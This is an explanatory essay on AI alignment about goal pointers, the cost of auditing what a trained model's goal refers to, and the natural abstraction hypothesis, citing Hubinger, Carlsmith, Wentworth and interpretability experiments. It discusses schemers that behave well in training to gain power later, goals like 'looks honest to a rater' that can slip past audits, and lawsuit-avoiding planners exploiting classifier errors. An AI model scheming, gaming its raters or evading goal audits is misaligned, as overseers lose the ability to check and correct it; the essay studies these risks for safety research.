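# Shared concepts between humans and AI, and the cost of checking what an AI's goal refers to

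## What is a goal pointer, and why is a short one not automatically easy to check?

A goal pointer is a short internal reference that makes one concept in an AI system the thing the system pursues. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and is part of a simplified picture of how a trained neural network might hold a goal. In that picture, the goal itself takes up very little room because most of its content is stored elsewhere in the network. A short pointer can still be hard to check, because it means nothing to someone who cannot look up what it refers to.

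A goal pointer points into the world model, the part of an AI system that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen. World models contain concepts, which are reusable internal variables that each stand for a kind of thing, a property or a relation, such as "tree" or "honesty". A mind's ontology is the full set of concepts it uses to describe the world. A goal pointer's referent is the concept it picks out and, through that concept, the things in the world that fall under it. For example, if a pointer leads to a system's concept of a gold coin, the referent is that concept plus whatever the concept covers, which may not be gold coins. A goal audit tries to establish what a system's goal refers to and whether that is what people intended.

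There is decent theoretical reason to expect a world model in capable systems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent which does well enough at a broad range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture. By a world model they mean an estimate of transition probabilities, that is, of how likely each next state is after each action. Suppose an agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals and always reaches at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable success rate. Then its choices under different goals determine each transition probability P to within

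√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and an even chance (P = 0.5), the error is at most about 0.075. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and it starts from a fixed list of environment states. So it shows that the agent contains the predictive information, but not which concepts the agent uses to hold it, which an auditor needs to know.

### A model in three parts

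The pointer picture draws heavily on a 2022 talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* To work out which kinds of goal training tends to produce, Hubinger treated a model as a combination of a world model, an optimisation procedure that works out how to achieve things, and an objective for that procedure. Any model that performs well has to understand the world and plan, so he held the world model and the procedure fixed and compared models only by the complexity of their objectives. He said he did not necessarily expect real models to have this structure.

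In his account, a network early in training might have a crude gold-coin detector wired to its actions. Its world model keeps improving, because understanding the world helps with nearly every task, and comes to represent gold coins much better than the detector does. Gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a network in small steps towards better performance, can then improve results by discarding the detector and connecting behaviour to the representation in the world model. The goal then no longer needs its own description of a coin, only a pointer to that representation.

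Hubinger also gave an example of how this goes wrong. A duckling has to care about its mother, and a very short rule can make it do so, which is to follow the first thing it sees after hatching. But a duckling that hatches among people follows a person. The rule fits on one line, but what it refers to depends on facts that it does not contain. Learning later which animal is its mother would not help the duckling, since the rule contains nothing about mothers.

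### Fifty bits

Some people expect training to favour schemers, AI systems that behave well during training as a way of getting power later, because a schemer can have a simpler goal. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates how much simpler that goal could be.

He first estimated how many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, a model needs to store a concept. He assumed a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as "honesty" and has at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves at most about a million parameters for each, which he thought was probably a large overestimate. But a capable model has to represent honesty anyway, and a schemer certainly does, since it has to understand what its trainers want. What matters is therefore how many extra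 parameters the model needs to turn a concept it already has into a goal.

For that he supposed a world model with 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, any of which could become the goal. Giving N things distinct labels of equal length takes log₂ N bits, so here 50 bits are enough. At one parameter per bit, the pointer costs 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network. The exact number of concepts hardly matters, because doubling it adds a single bit. (It is a lavish number in any case, about a thousand concepts for every parameter. With 10,000 concepts, 14 bits would do.)

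Labels can differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a model that keeps its simplest concepts at the front of an internal database, with "pleasure" at position 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at position 125,355. In binary, 15 takes four digits and 125,355 takes seventeen. Pointing to wabi-sabi therefore takes only thirteen more bits, even though in his invented figures it takes 10,000 parameters to store and pleasure takes 23.

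### Short for whom

Fifty bits is a description length: the number of bits it takes to specify something, given a stated vocabulary. The vocabulary here is the model's own list of concepts, and the figure means little without it. The same relativity affects the standard mathematical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal computer. Changing the computer changes the answer by at most a constant, since any universal computer can imitate any other after reading a suitable prefix. Theorists usually ignore the constant. Carlsmith was unsure when that is safe, and for a goal audit it plainly isn't, because the prefix corresponds to the model's dictionary. Roughly,

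L(goal) ≤ L(dictionary) + L(goal | dictionary),

where L is description length and the last term is the 50 bits. A reader who already holds the dictionary pays only the last term. An outsider has to pay for at least the relevant part of the dictionary too. If honesty really took a million parameters at 16 bits each, its entry would run to 16 million bits, some 320,000 times the length of its label. Even then the entry would probably make sense only in terms of other entries.

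An outsider learns nothing about the goal from the label alone. Suppose two systems have identical world models and the same 50-bit pointer, and we shuffle the labels in one of them. They still pursue the same goal if we adjust that system's pointer to match, but if we leave the pointer alone, they have different goals despite sharing the same 50 bits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes a parallel point about reinforcement learning, where designers express a goal as numerical rewards. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Rescaling a whole utility function, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change any preference it expresses, so the individual numbers get their meaning only from the preferences they stand for.

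The developer does hold the dictionary, since it has every parameter of the model on disk, so the obstacle is usually labour rather than missing information. The entry for a concept consists of numbers whose effects depend on other numbers, and somebody has to work out what they represent. If the auditor already has the same concept, they only need to find which familiar concept the entry matches. Picking one item out of 500,000, about the number of words in a large English dictionary, takes only 19 bits. Whether auditors can expect to share the model's concepts depends largely on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to the same concepts.

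### The work in an audit

A goal audit on this picture involves four tasks:

1. Find the pointer among everything else in the network.
2. Identify its referent.
3. Compare the referent with the concept people intended.
4. Confirm that the pointer actually drives behaviour.

Shared concepts help mainly with identifying what a goal pointer refers to and comparing that with what people wanted. They give little help with finding the pointer, which is also necessary for editing the goal, and they cannot show that the pointer has any influence.

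Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came close, on a small scale, to both finding a model's goal pointer and checking what it refers to. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and looked for where the model encodes the sub-task it is about to start. They identified 122 attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier text. To interpret the heads' output, they injected it into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was under way. When they used output from three tokens (word fragments) before the relevant code began, the answer matched the code the model went on to write more than 90 per cent of the time. They then transplanted the output into a half-written program in another programming language. The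 model carried out the original operation in the new language's syntax about 87 per cent of the time on average.

The referent was easy to identify here because the researchers had written the sub-tasks into the prompt in English, and the model had words to describe a palindrome check. The method did worse outside code. Across 39 tasks that required the model to learn a rule from examples, the readout identified the rule 36 per cent of the time on average, with scores above 80 per cent for antonyms and below 20 per cent for English-to-Spanish translation. People have the concept of translation, so sharing a concept with a model does not guarantee that a given tool will find the match.

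Researchers can also find a goal-related signal and show that it affects behaviour without learning what the goal is. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, that tracks whether the current approach is likely to succeed. They derived it from simulated games of guessing a hidden rule, and it carried over to 25 rules they had held back. Pushing the model one way along this direction made it stick with its approach to a mathematics problem, and pushing it the other way made it backtrack. But the same direction tracks likely success whether the model is doing mathematics, coding or guessing that a paragraph should contain a dash, so it can't be used to tell which of these the model is trying to do.

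The opposite failure is to find an objective, understand it, and predict the wrong behaviour from it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, describes a hypothetical hospital planner. A language model proposes many operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The objective is in one place and has a clear name. Belrose and Pope argue that with enough candidate plans, the system would choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. An auditor who read only the label "avoid lawsuits" would have missed this.

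### Whether there is a pointer to find

The main caveat is that a trained system may have no single place where it stores a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that methods that probe a model's internals assume that goals correspond to distinct internal states. Carlsmith treats whether they do as very much an open question in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, another section of his report. He calls a system "clean" if its thinking divides into a goal slot and a general engine for pursuing whatever the slot contains. A "messy" system gets its apparent goals from a tangle of heuristics and impulses that particular situations set off. He suspects that people fall somewhere in between, since they can plan for an arbitrary new task but also take a biscuit when they pass the jar, without having decided to. Belrose and Pope go further and expect training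 not to produce a separate goal slot at all, because the flexibility to pursue any goal takes a lot of resources and specialised systems do better at the tasks they face.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a goal needs an exact referent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, given that the dots in its pond are nearly always flies. They reply that there is no precise fact of the matter, and that training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. That answer may be enough for frogs, but it is less reassuring for an audit, because people want audits largely out of worry about unusual situations, where a small black dot may not be a fly.

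The coding experiment gives some evidence against a single store, at least for short-term goals. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut their 122 heads off from the task, the model still mostly completed it, apparently by using other heads. Performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. The model also kept re-reading the task from the prompt, and did not seem to carry its sub-goal as one lasting state. When the researchers swapped what the 250 heads read there, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. A goal instilled by training might work differently, because the model would have no prompt to re-read it from.

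With chat assistants, it is not obvious whose goal an auditor should look for. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model is like an author and the assistant a character it writes, so goals belong most naturally to the character. They leave open whether the underlying network has any agency of its own. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values a model expresses shift substantially with minor changes of context, which makes them harder to read from one fixed vector. Some goals may also be too detailed for a pointer. The essay *On Goal-Models* suggests thinking of a goal as a detailed model of how the world should be, like an architect's vision of a cathedral. If the world model does not already have that vision as a concept, the goal itself has to contain it, which takes more than 50 bits.

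Carlsmith called the pointer in his calculation a toy model and doubted that one should rely on it. He trusted the "database" of concepts even less. The database idea depends on a particular account of how a network stores and looks up concepts, and anyone using it would still have to explain why concepts that are simple to store should also be simple to point at. Carlsmith found it plausible that training would instead repurpose the parameters that already represent a concept, so that the concept itself guides behaviour. An auditor would then have no separate label to find, but would still have to work out what the concept covers.

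## How would shared concepts make the check cheap?

The argument that shared concepts make an AI's goal easy to check comes mostly from researchers who were looking for ways to change an AI's goal, and not all of it applies to checking one.

### The argument and where it comes from

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, proposes a plan called "Just Retarget the Search". The plan assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI ends up with an internal concept of something people would be content for it to pursue, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search, a process inside the network that takes any goal and looks for ways to achieve it. With good enough tools for working out what a network's internal activity represents (interpretability tools),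 people could then find the concept and the search process, and make the concept the search's goal, replacing whatever goal the system had before.

A goal audit needs similar tools, but it reads the connection and leaves it alone. Adapted to that purpose, the argument goes like this:

1. The system's goal is a pointer to a concept in its world model.
2. The structure of the world favours certain concepts, so systems that learn to predict the world well tend to form them, whatever their design.
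3. People have formed the same concepts, including concepts of the things they care about.
4. The pointer therefore leads to a concept that the auditor already has.
5. Picking one item from a list that both sides hold takes very little information, so identifying the referent is cheap.

The argument has a gap because an AI could have every human concept and many others, and its pointer could lead to one of the others. This doesn't undermine Wentworth's plan, in which people choose the new target and only need the AI to have at least one suitable concept. But auditors have to check a target that training has already set. They also need something like the claim in AISafety.info's introductory article *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* that a very powerful AI would do all its thinking in concepts that people can understand.

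Wentworth's claim is usually more modest. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he expects that most human concepts translate faithfully into a strong AI's ontology, and that the translation "isn't super-long". He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic alignment researcher, is basically right to disagree. But this claim is about translating human concepts into the AI's terms, not about how much of the AI's ontology people could understand.

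The modest claim is still enough for an audit that only has to pass or fail a system. If people want the system to pursue honesty, the auditor finds the system's concept of honesty and checks whether the goal pointer points to it. If it points to something else, the system fails, even if nobody can tell what that is. Only an auditor who wants to name the actual goal needs that goal to be a shared concept too.

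Humans and an AI can share concepts without sharing goals. Two chess players can see the board in the same terms, such as material and king safety, and want opposite results. Some people hope that shared concepts would at least make the right goal easy to train, since a network that already has the right concept would need little further training to pursue it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gave this roughly a 10 per cent chance of working, although he expected the part about natural abstractions to hold. The problem is that human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns from their ratings can score better by pursuing what they will approve than by pursuing what they want.

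An easy check would be useful here. People have the concepts "honest" and "looks honest to a rater" and know the difference between them. Most training examples would not show which one a system is pursuing, but reading its goal pointer could.

### Reading the whole world model at once

Even with shared concepts, matching the numbers in the network to concepts one at a time would be slow. At an hour per concept, one person would need more than 500 working years to match a million concepts, although an auditor checking a single goal would need only some of them.

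*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), by Thane Ruthenis, argues that there may be a way to interpret an AI's whole world model at once. A planner cannot know in advance which facts will matter, so it needs access to the whole model. Ruthenis imagines an AI that plays chess with someone while arguing with them. The opponent's moves reveal something about how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the game, so the AI does better if it can use what it knows about each activity in the other. Many parts of a capable system would need to look up concepts like this, which should push it towards storing them all in a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could then interpret the entire world model "in one fell swoop".

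Ruthenis also gives some evidence against this picture. ROME, a 2022 method for editing facts inside language models, can make a model act as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. But the edited model doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. It presumably would if it kept everything it knew about Rome in one place. Edits to facts about cheese likewise fail to spread to particular kinds of cheese. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers failed to recognise the unified world model and partly because the models of the time were too weak to need one. Both explanations could be right, but the ROME results support neither. The results are stronger evidence against a single store of knowledge than against a common format, since a network could store its facts in different places and still use the same format for all of them.

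The larger problem for an audit is that Ruthenis assumes tools that can read the system's world model but not its plans or values. That is acceptable if the aim is to install a new goal, and one of Ruthenis's suggestions is to keep only the world model and train a new decision-making part on top of it. But an auditor wants to know about the goal the system already has. A very self-aware system might describe its own goals in its world model, but Ruthenis advises against relying on this because a system that advanced is probably not safe to examine.

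Reading the world model tells the auditor which concept each internal encoding represents, but the auditor still needs to find what selects one of those encodings as the AI's goal. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024), a project on agents trained by reward, separates these problems in the same way. It aimed to locate whatever sets an agent's goal, and left aside which internal encoding corresponds to the goal that people want.

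### Defining a human without the concept

Suppose people want to give an AI the modest goal of keeping at least one human alive. If the AI has the concept "human", they can specify the goal with little more than a reference to that concept. Now suppose the AI lacks it but has the concepts "feathers" and "biped". According to an ancient anecdote, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by plucking a chicken. An AI told to keep one featherless biped alive could likewise satisfy the goal with a plucked chicken. If people added "that is not a chicken", they would still have to rule out a plucked turkey.

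As a rough illustration, suppose the AI has about a million concepts and each mention of one takes 20 bits. "Human" would take 20 bits. "Featherless biped that is not a chicken" mentions three concepts, so it would take 60 bits, plus a few for the logic that joins them, and each further exception would add at least 20. The extra bits are trivial to store. The long definition is hard to get right because somebody has to think of every exception, and a system searching hard for easy ways to satisfy the definition may well find a missed exception, such as a plucked turkey, before any person does.

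In this example, people are writing a human target in the AI's concepts, whereas an audit reads the AI's target in human ones. The two description lengths are

L(human target | AI concepts) and L(AI target | human concepts),

and they needn't be equal. If the goal of this feather-minded AI is to have as many feathers as possible, people can read it easily, because they have the concept "feathers" too. They would still struggle to write "human" in its vocabulary. With an AI that has all the human concepts and many more, it could be the other way round: people could give it a goal in a word and be unable to say in a thousand words what its present goal is. How well an AI understands human requests is therefore poor evidence of how easy its own goal would be to read.

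Wentworth did not expect even a suitable target to correspond to a single ready-made concept. He thought people would probably have to write it "in the AI's internal concept-language", and that they would need experiments to find out which targets that language can express easily. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". Elsewhere, he has said he is more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that "human values" is itself one. If goals that people write are likely to combine several concepts, the goals that training produces may do so too, and an auditor would then have to interpret the combination rather than a single concept.

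### Twenty questions

In the best case, the check could take only a few questions. Suppose the AI and the auditor share 2^20 (1,048,576) concepts, and the goal pointer leads to one of them. If the auditor asks yes/no questions that each halve the remaining candidates, and every answer is correct, 2^(20−k) candidates are left after k questions. Ten questions leave 1,024 candidates, and twenty leave one.

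Each "question" would be an experiment. The auditor might show the network a street scene and see whether the concept the pointer refers to becomes active. If it does, the concept is probably not "glacier" but could still be "bicycle". An auditor who shares the network's concepts can use their own understanding of streets and bicycles to work out what each result rules out. Without shared concepts, the auditor would have no list of candidates to narrow down.

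Real questions would rarely split the candidates evenly. If each question singles out a tenth of the remaining candidates, it provides only about 0.47 bits on average, and identifying the concept takes around 43 questions instead of 20. Wrong answers increase the number further. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a set of 20 answers is entirely correct only 12 per cent of the time. Asking each of the 20 questions seven times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 95 per cent, but requires 140 questions in total.

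That still takes little work, but it assumes that errors are independent. Repeating a test does not help if the tool usually misreads the concept, as Sen Sharma and colleagues' readout did with English-to-Spanish translation.

Goals made of several concepts need not be much harder to check if the auditor can examine the parts separately. Five concepts take about 100 questions, plus a few to find out how they fit together, since "protect the patient from the doctor" is not the same goal as "protect the doctor from the patient". But if the auditor can only test guesses at the whole goal, there are up to 2^100 combinations (about 10^30) to search, which is infeasible even with complete agreement about the individual concepts.

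The biggest omission is the work of building the shared dictionary. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes translation between a network's concepts and human ones as a two-sided problem. On the network's side, it warns researchers against simply deciding which parts of the network count as its concepts. Many have tried single neurons, for example, and found that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. On the human side, if the translation is in English, someone has to check that readers take the words to mean what the network's concept covers. Wentworth thinks networks look hopelessly complicated largely because people have picked the wrong units to describe them in. He may be right, but in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he still called the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open".

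The dictionary may also go out of date. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) points out that a network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of what people care about may be fuzzy. The essay compares this to an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist cares about something closer to whether animals' welfare matters morally, but doesn't have that concept yet, and their question could develop in several directions as they learn more. An AI with a fuzzy goal could likewise pass an audit, learn more, and then pursue something different without any change to the pointer. The auditor would then have to repeat the check as the system learned, but would already have most of a dictionary after the first time.

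### Does the goal have to be in a search process?

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called retargeting the search an interesting baseline but raised two main objections. First, he doubted that the AI systems people worry about would work by retargetable search. A model that can run 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans and pick the best. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work has gone into generating those plans, and changing how the model chooses between them may not achieve much.

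Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. To find a way through a maze, a program can at first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which routes are promising. The same method works for any other destination. He expects capable systems to have general methods for producing such guides for any goal. He also pointed out that people already take on all sorts of goals. One man's job, for example, had included prototyping an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

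Shah came to accept this as a plausible design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search. Mark Xu, another participant, gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. One could in principle give its search a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its methods for judging positions are all designed for winning, so it would probably perform badly at the new goal.

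Xu's point is a good objection to editing goals, but it matters much less for an audit, because an auditor can find out that Stockfish's goal is to win without making it good at collecting pawns. Shah's point about where plans come from matters more. If a system's habits determine which plans it considers, an auditor could read its goal correctly and still be surprised by what it does.

Long-term goals pose a similar problem. In the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, one critic thought that a century or so of research might make it possible to edit a person's brain so that they worked on a mathematics problem for ten minutes. The critic thought it would be far harder to make someone alone on an island work on it for much of fifty years, because they would eventually wonder why they were doing it, and a mix of habits, principles and other interests would take over. Another commenter replied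 that people can plan for goals they don't hold almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning ability really is separable from goals. Both seem partly right. A mind that can take on a task for ten minutes must have somewhere to hold a short-term goal, but its long-term values might not be stored in any one place. An auditor who found the short-term goal of such a mind would learn only its current task, and people usually want to learn more than that from an audit.

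### Partial readings and wrong goals

Shah's other objection was that retargeting the search gains little from interpretability tools that only partly work. He preferred methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even with crude tools, one debater could show that the other was thinking about making pathogens, and the judge could draw the obvious conclusion. A hint like that isn't enough to change an AI's goal safely. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this point and on the doubt about retargetable search.

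A goal audit can make better use of partial tools. In the twenty-questions example, an auditor who gets only ten answers still has 1,024 candidates and can't tell which one is the goal. But if the intended concept is not among them, the system has failed the audit. A wrong goal picked at random would pass ten questions only about one time in a thousand. However, the wrong goals that training produces tend to be ones that do well in training, like "looks honest to a rater". These are more likely to pass than random ones, because they give the same answers as the intended goal to most of the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

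Finding a wrong goal would be useful even if nobody could edit it. A participant in the original discussion suggested retraining the model with changes meant to steer it towards the intended goal, then checking it again before use. If the goal formed partway through training, it might not be necessary to repeat all of the training. Retraining too many times is risky because a model will eventually pass, either because its goal is right or because the check misreads it.

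*Is Interpretability All We Need?* (2023) suggests an even simpler method, a detector for signs that a language model is playing a character with some undesirable attribute, such as being a supervillain. That is fine in a superhero comic, but if it happens while the model is helping to plan a disarmament conference, people throw the text away and start again. The detector has to catch nearly every supervillain, but some false alarms are acceptable because each one only means another attempt. The model's idea of a supervillain has to be close enough to ours, but the detector doesn't need a dictionary of a million concepts.

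## Why might different minds form the same concepts?

The main reason to expect an AI to share people's concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth divides it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: most physical systems have a short summary that contains nearly everything about them that matters far away.
2. Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.
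3. Human compatibility: people's everyday concepts are among those summaries.

He treats convergence as a mathematical claim and the other two as empirical ones. Any one of them could be false even if the others were true. For instance, there might be many equally good ways to summarise the world, and each mind might settle on a different one. Or AIs might converge on concepts that people never formed.

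### Summaries that many minds could share

Abstractability is the least controversial of the three. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains a huge number of molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone across the room who wants to catch it needs to know little else, because the details of individual molecules get lost in noise long before they could affect anything that far away.

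Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change this. Suppose we want to predict the velocity of one particle in a sealed box of gas an hour from now. Someone who knew the exact position and velocity of every particle, and had a big enough computer, could in principle work it out. Everyone else, however clever, can only give the spread of velocities that follows from the gas's temperature. No other concept would improve the prediction short of simulating every collision. The hope behind the hypothesis is that something similar is true of concepts such as "tree" and "window".

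*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's work, separates several things it could mean for minds to converge on the same concepts. One possibility is that all minds draw on the same limited stock of concepts, but each learns a different part of it. An AI could then think entirely in natural concepts that people don't have. A stronger version rules this out by adding that any sufficiently general mind can learn any natural concept once it becomes relevant, as someone who has never seen snow soon gets the idea when it falls. Even then, some concepts may be too complicated for a human brain.

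The shared concepts also have to form a list. A rotating gear has a speed and a temperature, but a mind could instead track a mixture of the two, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and if each mind used its own, an auditor would have no fixed set of candidates to narrow down with yes/no questions. Wentworth's hypothesis requires natural concepts to be more or less separate, but Chan and colleagues point out that none of the mathematics they reviewed showed that they are.

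The best everyday evidence for shared concepts is how quickly children learn words. A one-megabyte picture consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to divide them into those that show an apple and those that don't. A child who had to choose among all of these would need an impossible number of examples. Wentworth argues on AXRP that because children often need only one or two, they must already have a fairly short list of things a word might mean. This is much weaker evidence about minds in general than about people, who have similar brains and senses. Experiments on neural networks are more useful for the general question.

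### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical condition under which one mind can translate its concepts into another's. In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a model to explain the same observations. The models contain latent variables, or latents, which are quantities an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Temperature is a latent for someone who can only see molecules moving. Latents represent concepts in this theory.

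Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent Λ is natural if it has two properties. First, once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about X₂ by examining X₁. Second, Λ is redundant, meaning you can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

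Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, two well-separated chunks each have enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because once you know the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one gives practically no further information about the other.

Other facts about the gas have only one of the two properties. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is redundant, since you can work it out from either chunk, but it doesn't mediate. If you know only that the gas is above 50°C, you still learn more about one chunk by measuring the other at 80°C. The temperature together with a record of every molecule in the left-hand chunk does mediate, but it isn't redundant, because you can't work out that record from the right-hand chunk. So a variable with both properties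 must contain enough information to mediate, but nothing that you couldn't work out from either chunk alone.

Which latents are natural depends on the parts one compares. If two pistons full of gas push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures. Pressure is then natural across the pair, while temperature is natural only within each piston. If the gas freezes into a rigid block, the block's position and orientation become natural latents, because any piece of the block is enough to work them out.

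Sometimes there is no natural latent. For two flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the obvious candidate is the bias, which mediates between them, but one flip is far from enough to determine it. Everyday concepts have a similar problem when the parts are small, since one atom of a dog could just as well belong to a cat. A person's honesty may be like the coin's bias. One conversation seldom reveals it, although a few hundred might, so whether honesty counts as natural could depend on how much behaviour each part includes.

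### A mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier version of the work, compares the mediator to a pipe between the two parts. Anything that both parts contain must have come through the pipe, so the pipe contains it too.

The exact version has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant for that value of Λ. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′. In the gas example, knowing the temperature is enough to tell whether the gas is above 50°C.

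Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once Λ is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after examining either part alone. The average uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

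Their worked example involves Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each batch, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med = 0. The first batch's majority side is almost redundant, because Carol can read it from the first batch, and after seeing only the second she is uncertain about it by 0.058 bits on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, out of the one bit of uncertainty she started with. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is roughly three times the actual value.

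Carol's uncertainty varies widely between coins, though. A thousand flips let her estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so she has real doubt about the majority side only if the coin is within about 0.03 of fair. About 6 per cent of the possible coins are that close. Her uncertainty can approach a full bit for those coins, but it is close to zero for nearly all the others. A small average error can therefore hide large errors in a few cases, which matters when deciding how closely concepts have to match.

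The bias itself is harder to determine than the majority side. Estimates from two batches of flips agree only to within a few percentage points, so neither batch gives the exact value. The earlier version of the theory allowed for this by requiring only that both parts provide the same information about the latent, but its guarantees of translation were weaker. It is still an open problem whether a latent that is natural in this looser sense always comes with one that is natural in the strict sense.

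### When one agent can rely on a translation

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations of X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

One half follows directly from the central theorem. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines hers.

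The other half follows because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, since once he knows X₁, he learns nothing new about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is what redundancy means. We still need the assumption that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could use a constant such as 7, which is a function of anything Bob might choose but explains nothing.

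If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

None of this proves that Alice or Bob will form natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer informal reasons to expect it. Any other mediator contains at least as much information as a natural latent, so a mind with limited memory has reason to keep the natural latent. A natural latent also contains everything that is redundant across the parts, which makes it useful to a mind that can't rely on any single observation. But Chan and colleagues objected in 2023 that no theorem showed that evolution or training selects for such concepts, and the 2025 paper doesn't contain one.

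Good performance alone can't force a mind to use natural concepts. On AXRP, Wentworth points out that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He expects the pressure towards them to come from something else, such as a need for strategies that still work when the data change a little.

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* is a separate theory of concepts that offers another way to get the same kind of guarantee, that different minds' concepts must correspond. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists it among the main work in this area.

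### Which way the guarantee runs

An auditor reading an AI's goal has to express the AI's referent in human terms, so the AI has to take Alice's role. The guarantee applies if the AI's referent is natural and people have latents that mediate between the same parts of the world. If only the human concept is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's concept, but the AI's concept need not be a function of the human one.

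Suppose an AI monitors the two chunks of gas using a single latent, made up of the temperature and the record of every molecule in the left-hand chunk. The people who run it think only about temperature. Their concept is natural, so the AI's latent determines it, and in principle they could tell the AI to keep the gas at 20°C. But suppose the AI's existing goal is to produce a particular arrangement of molecules on the left. They could learn almost nothing from a thermometer about whether the AI was achieving that goal.

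The naturalness of human concepts therefore helps people who want to give an AI a new goal more than people who want to read its present one. It helps even a pass-or-fail audit less than one might expect, because the theorem shows that the AI's latents determine the human concept, but not that the AI stores it as a separate variable. In the gas example, an auditor could extract the temperature from the AI's latent, find that the goal pointer leads to that latent, and wrongly conclude that the AI's goal was about temperature.

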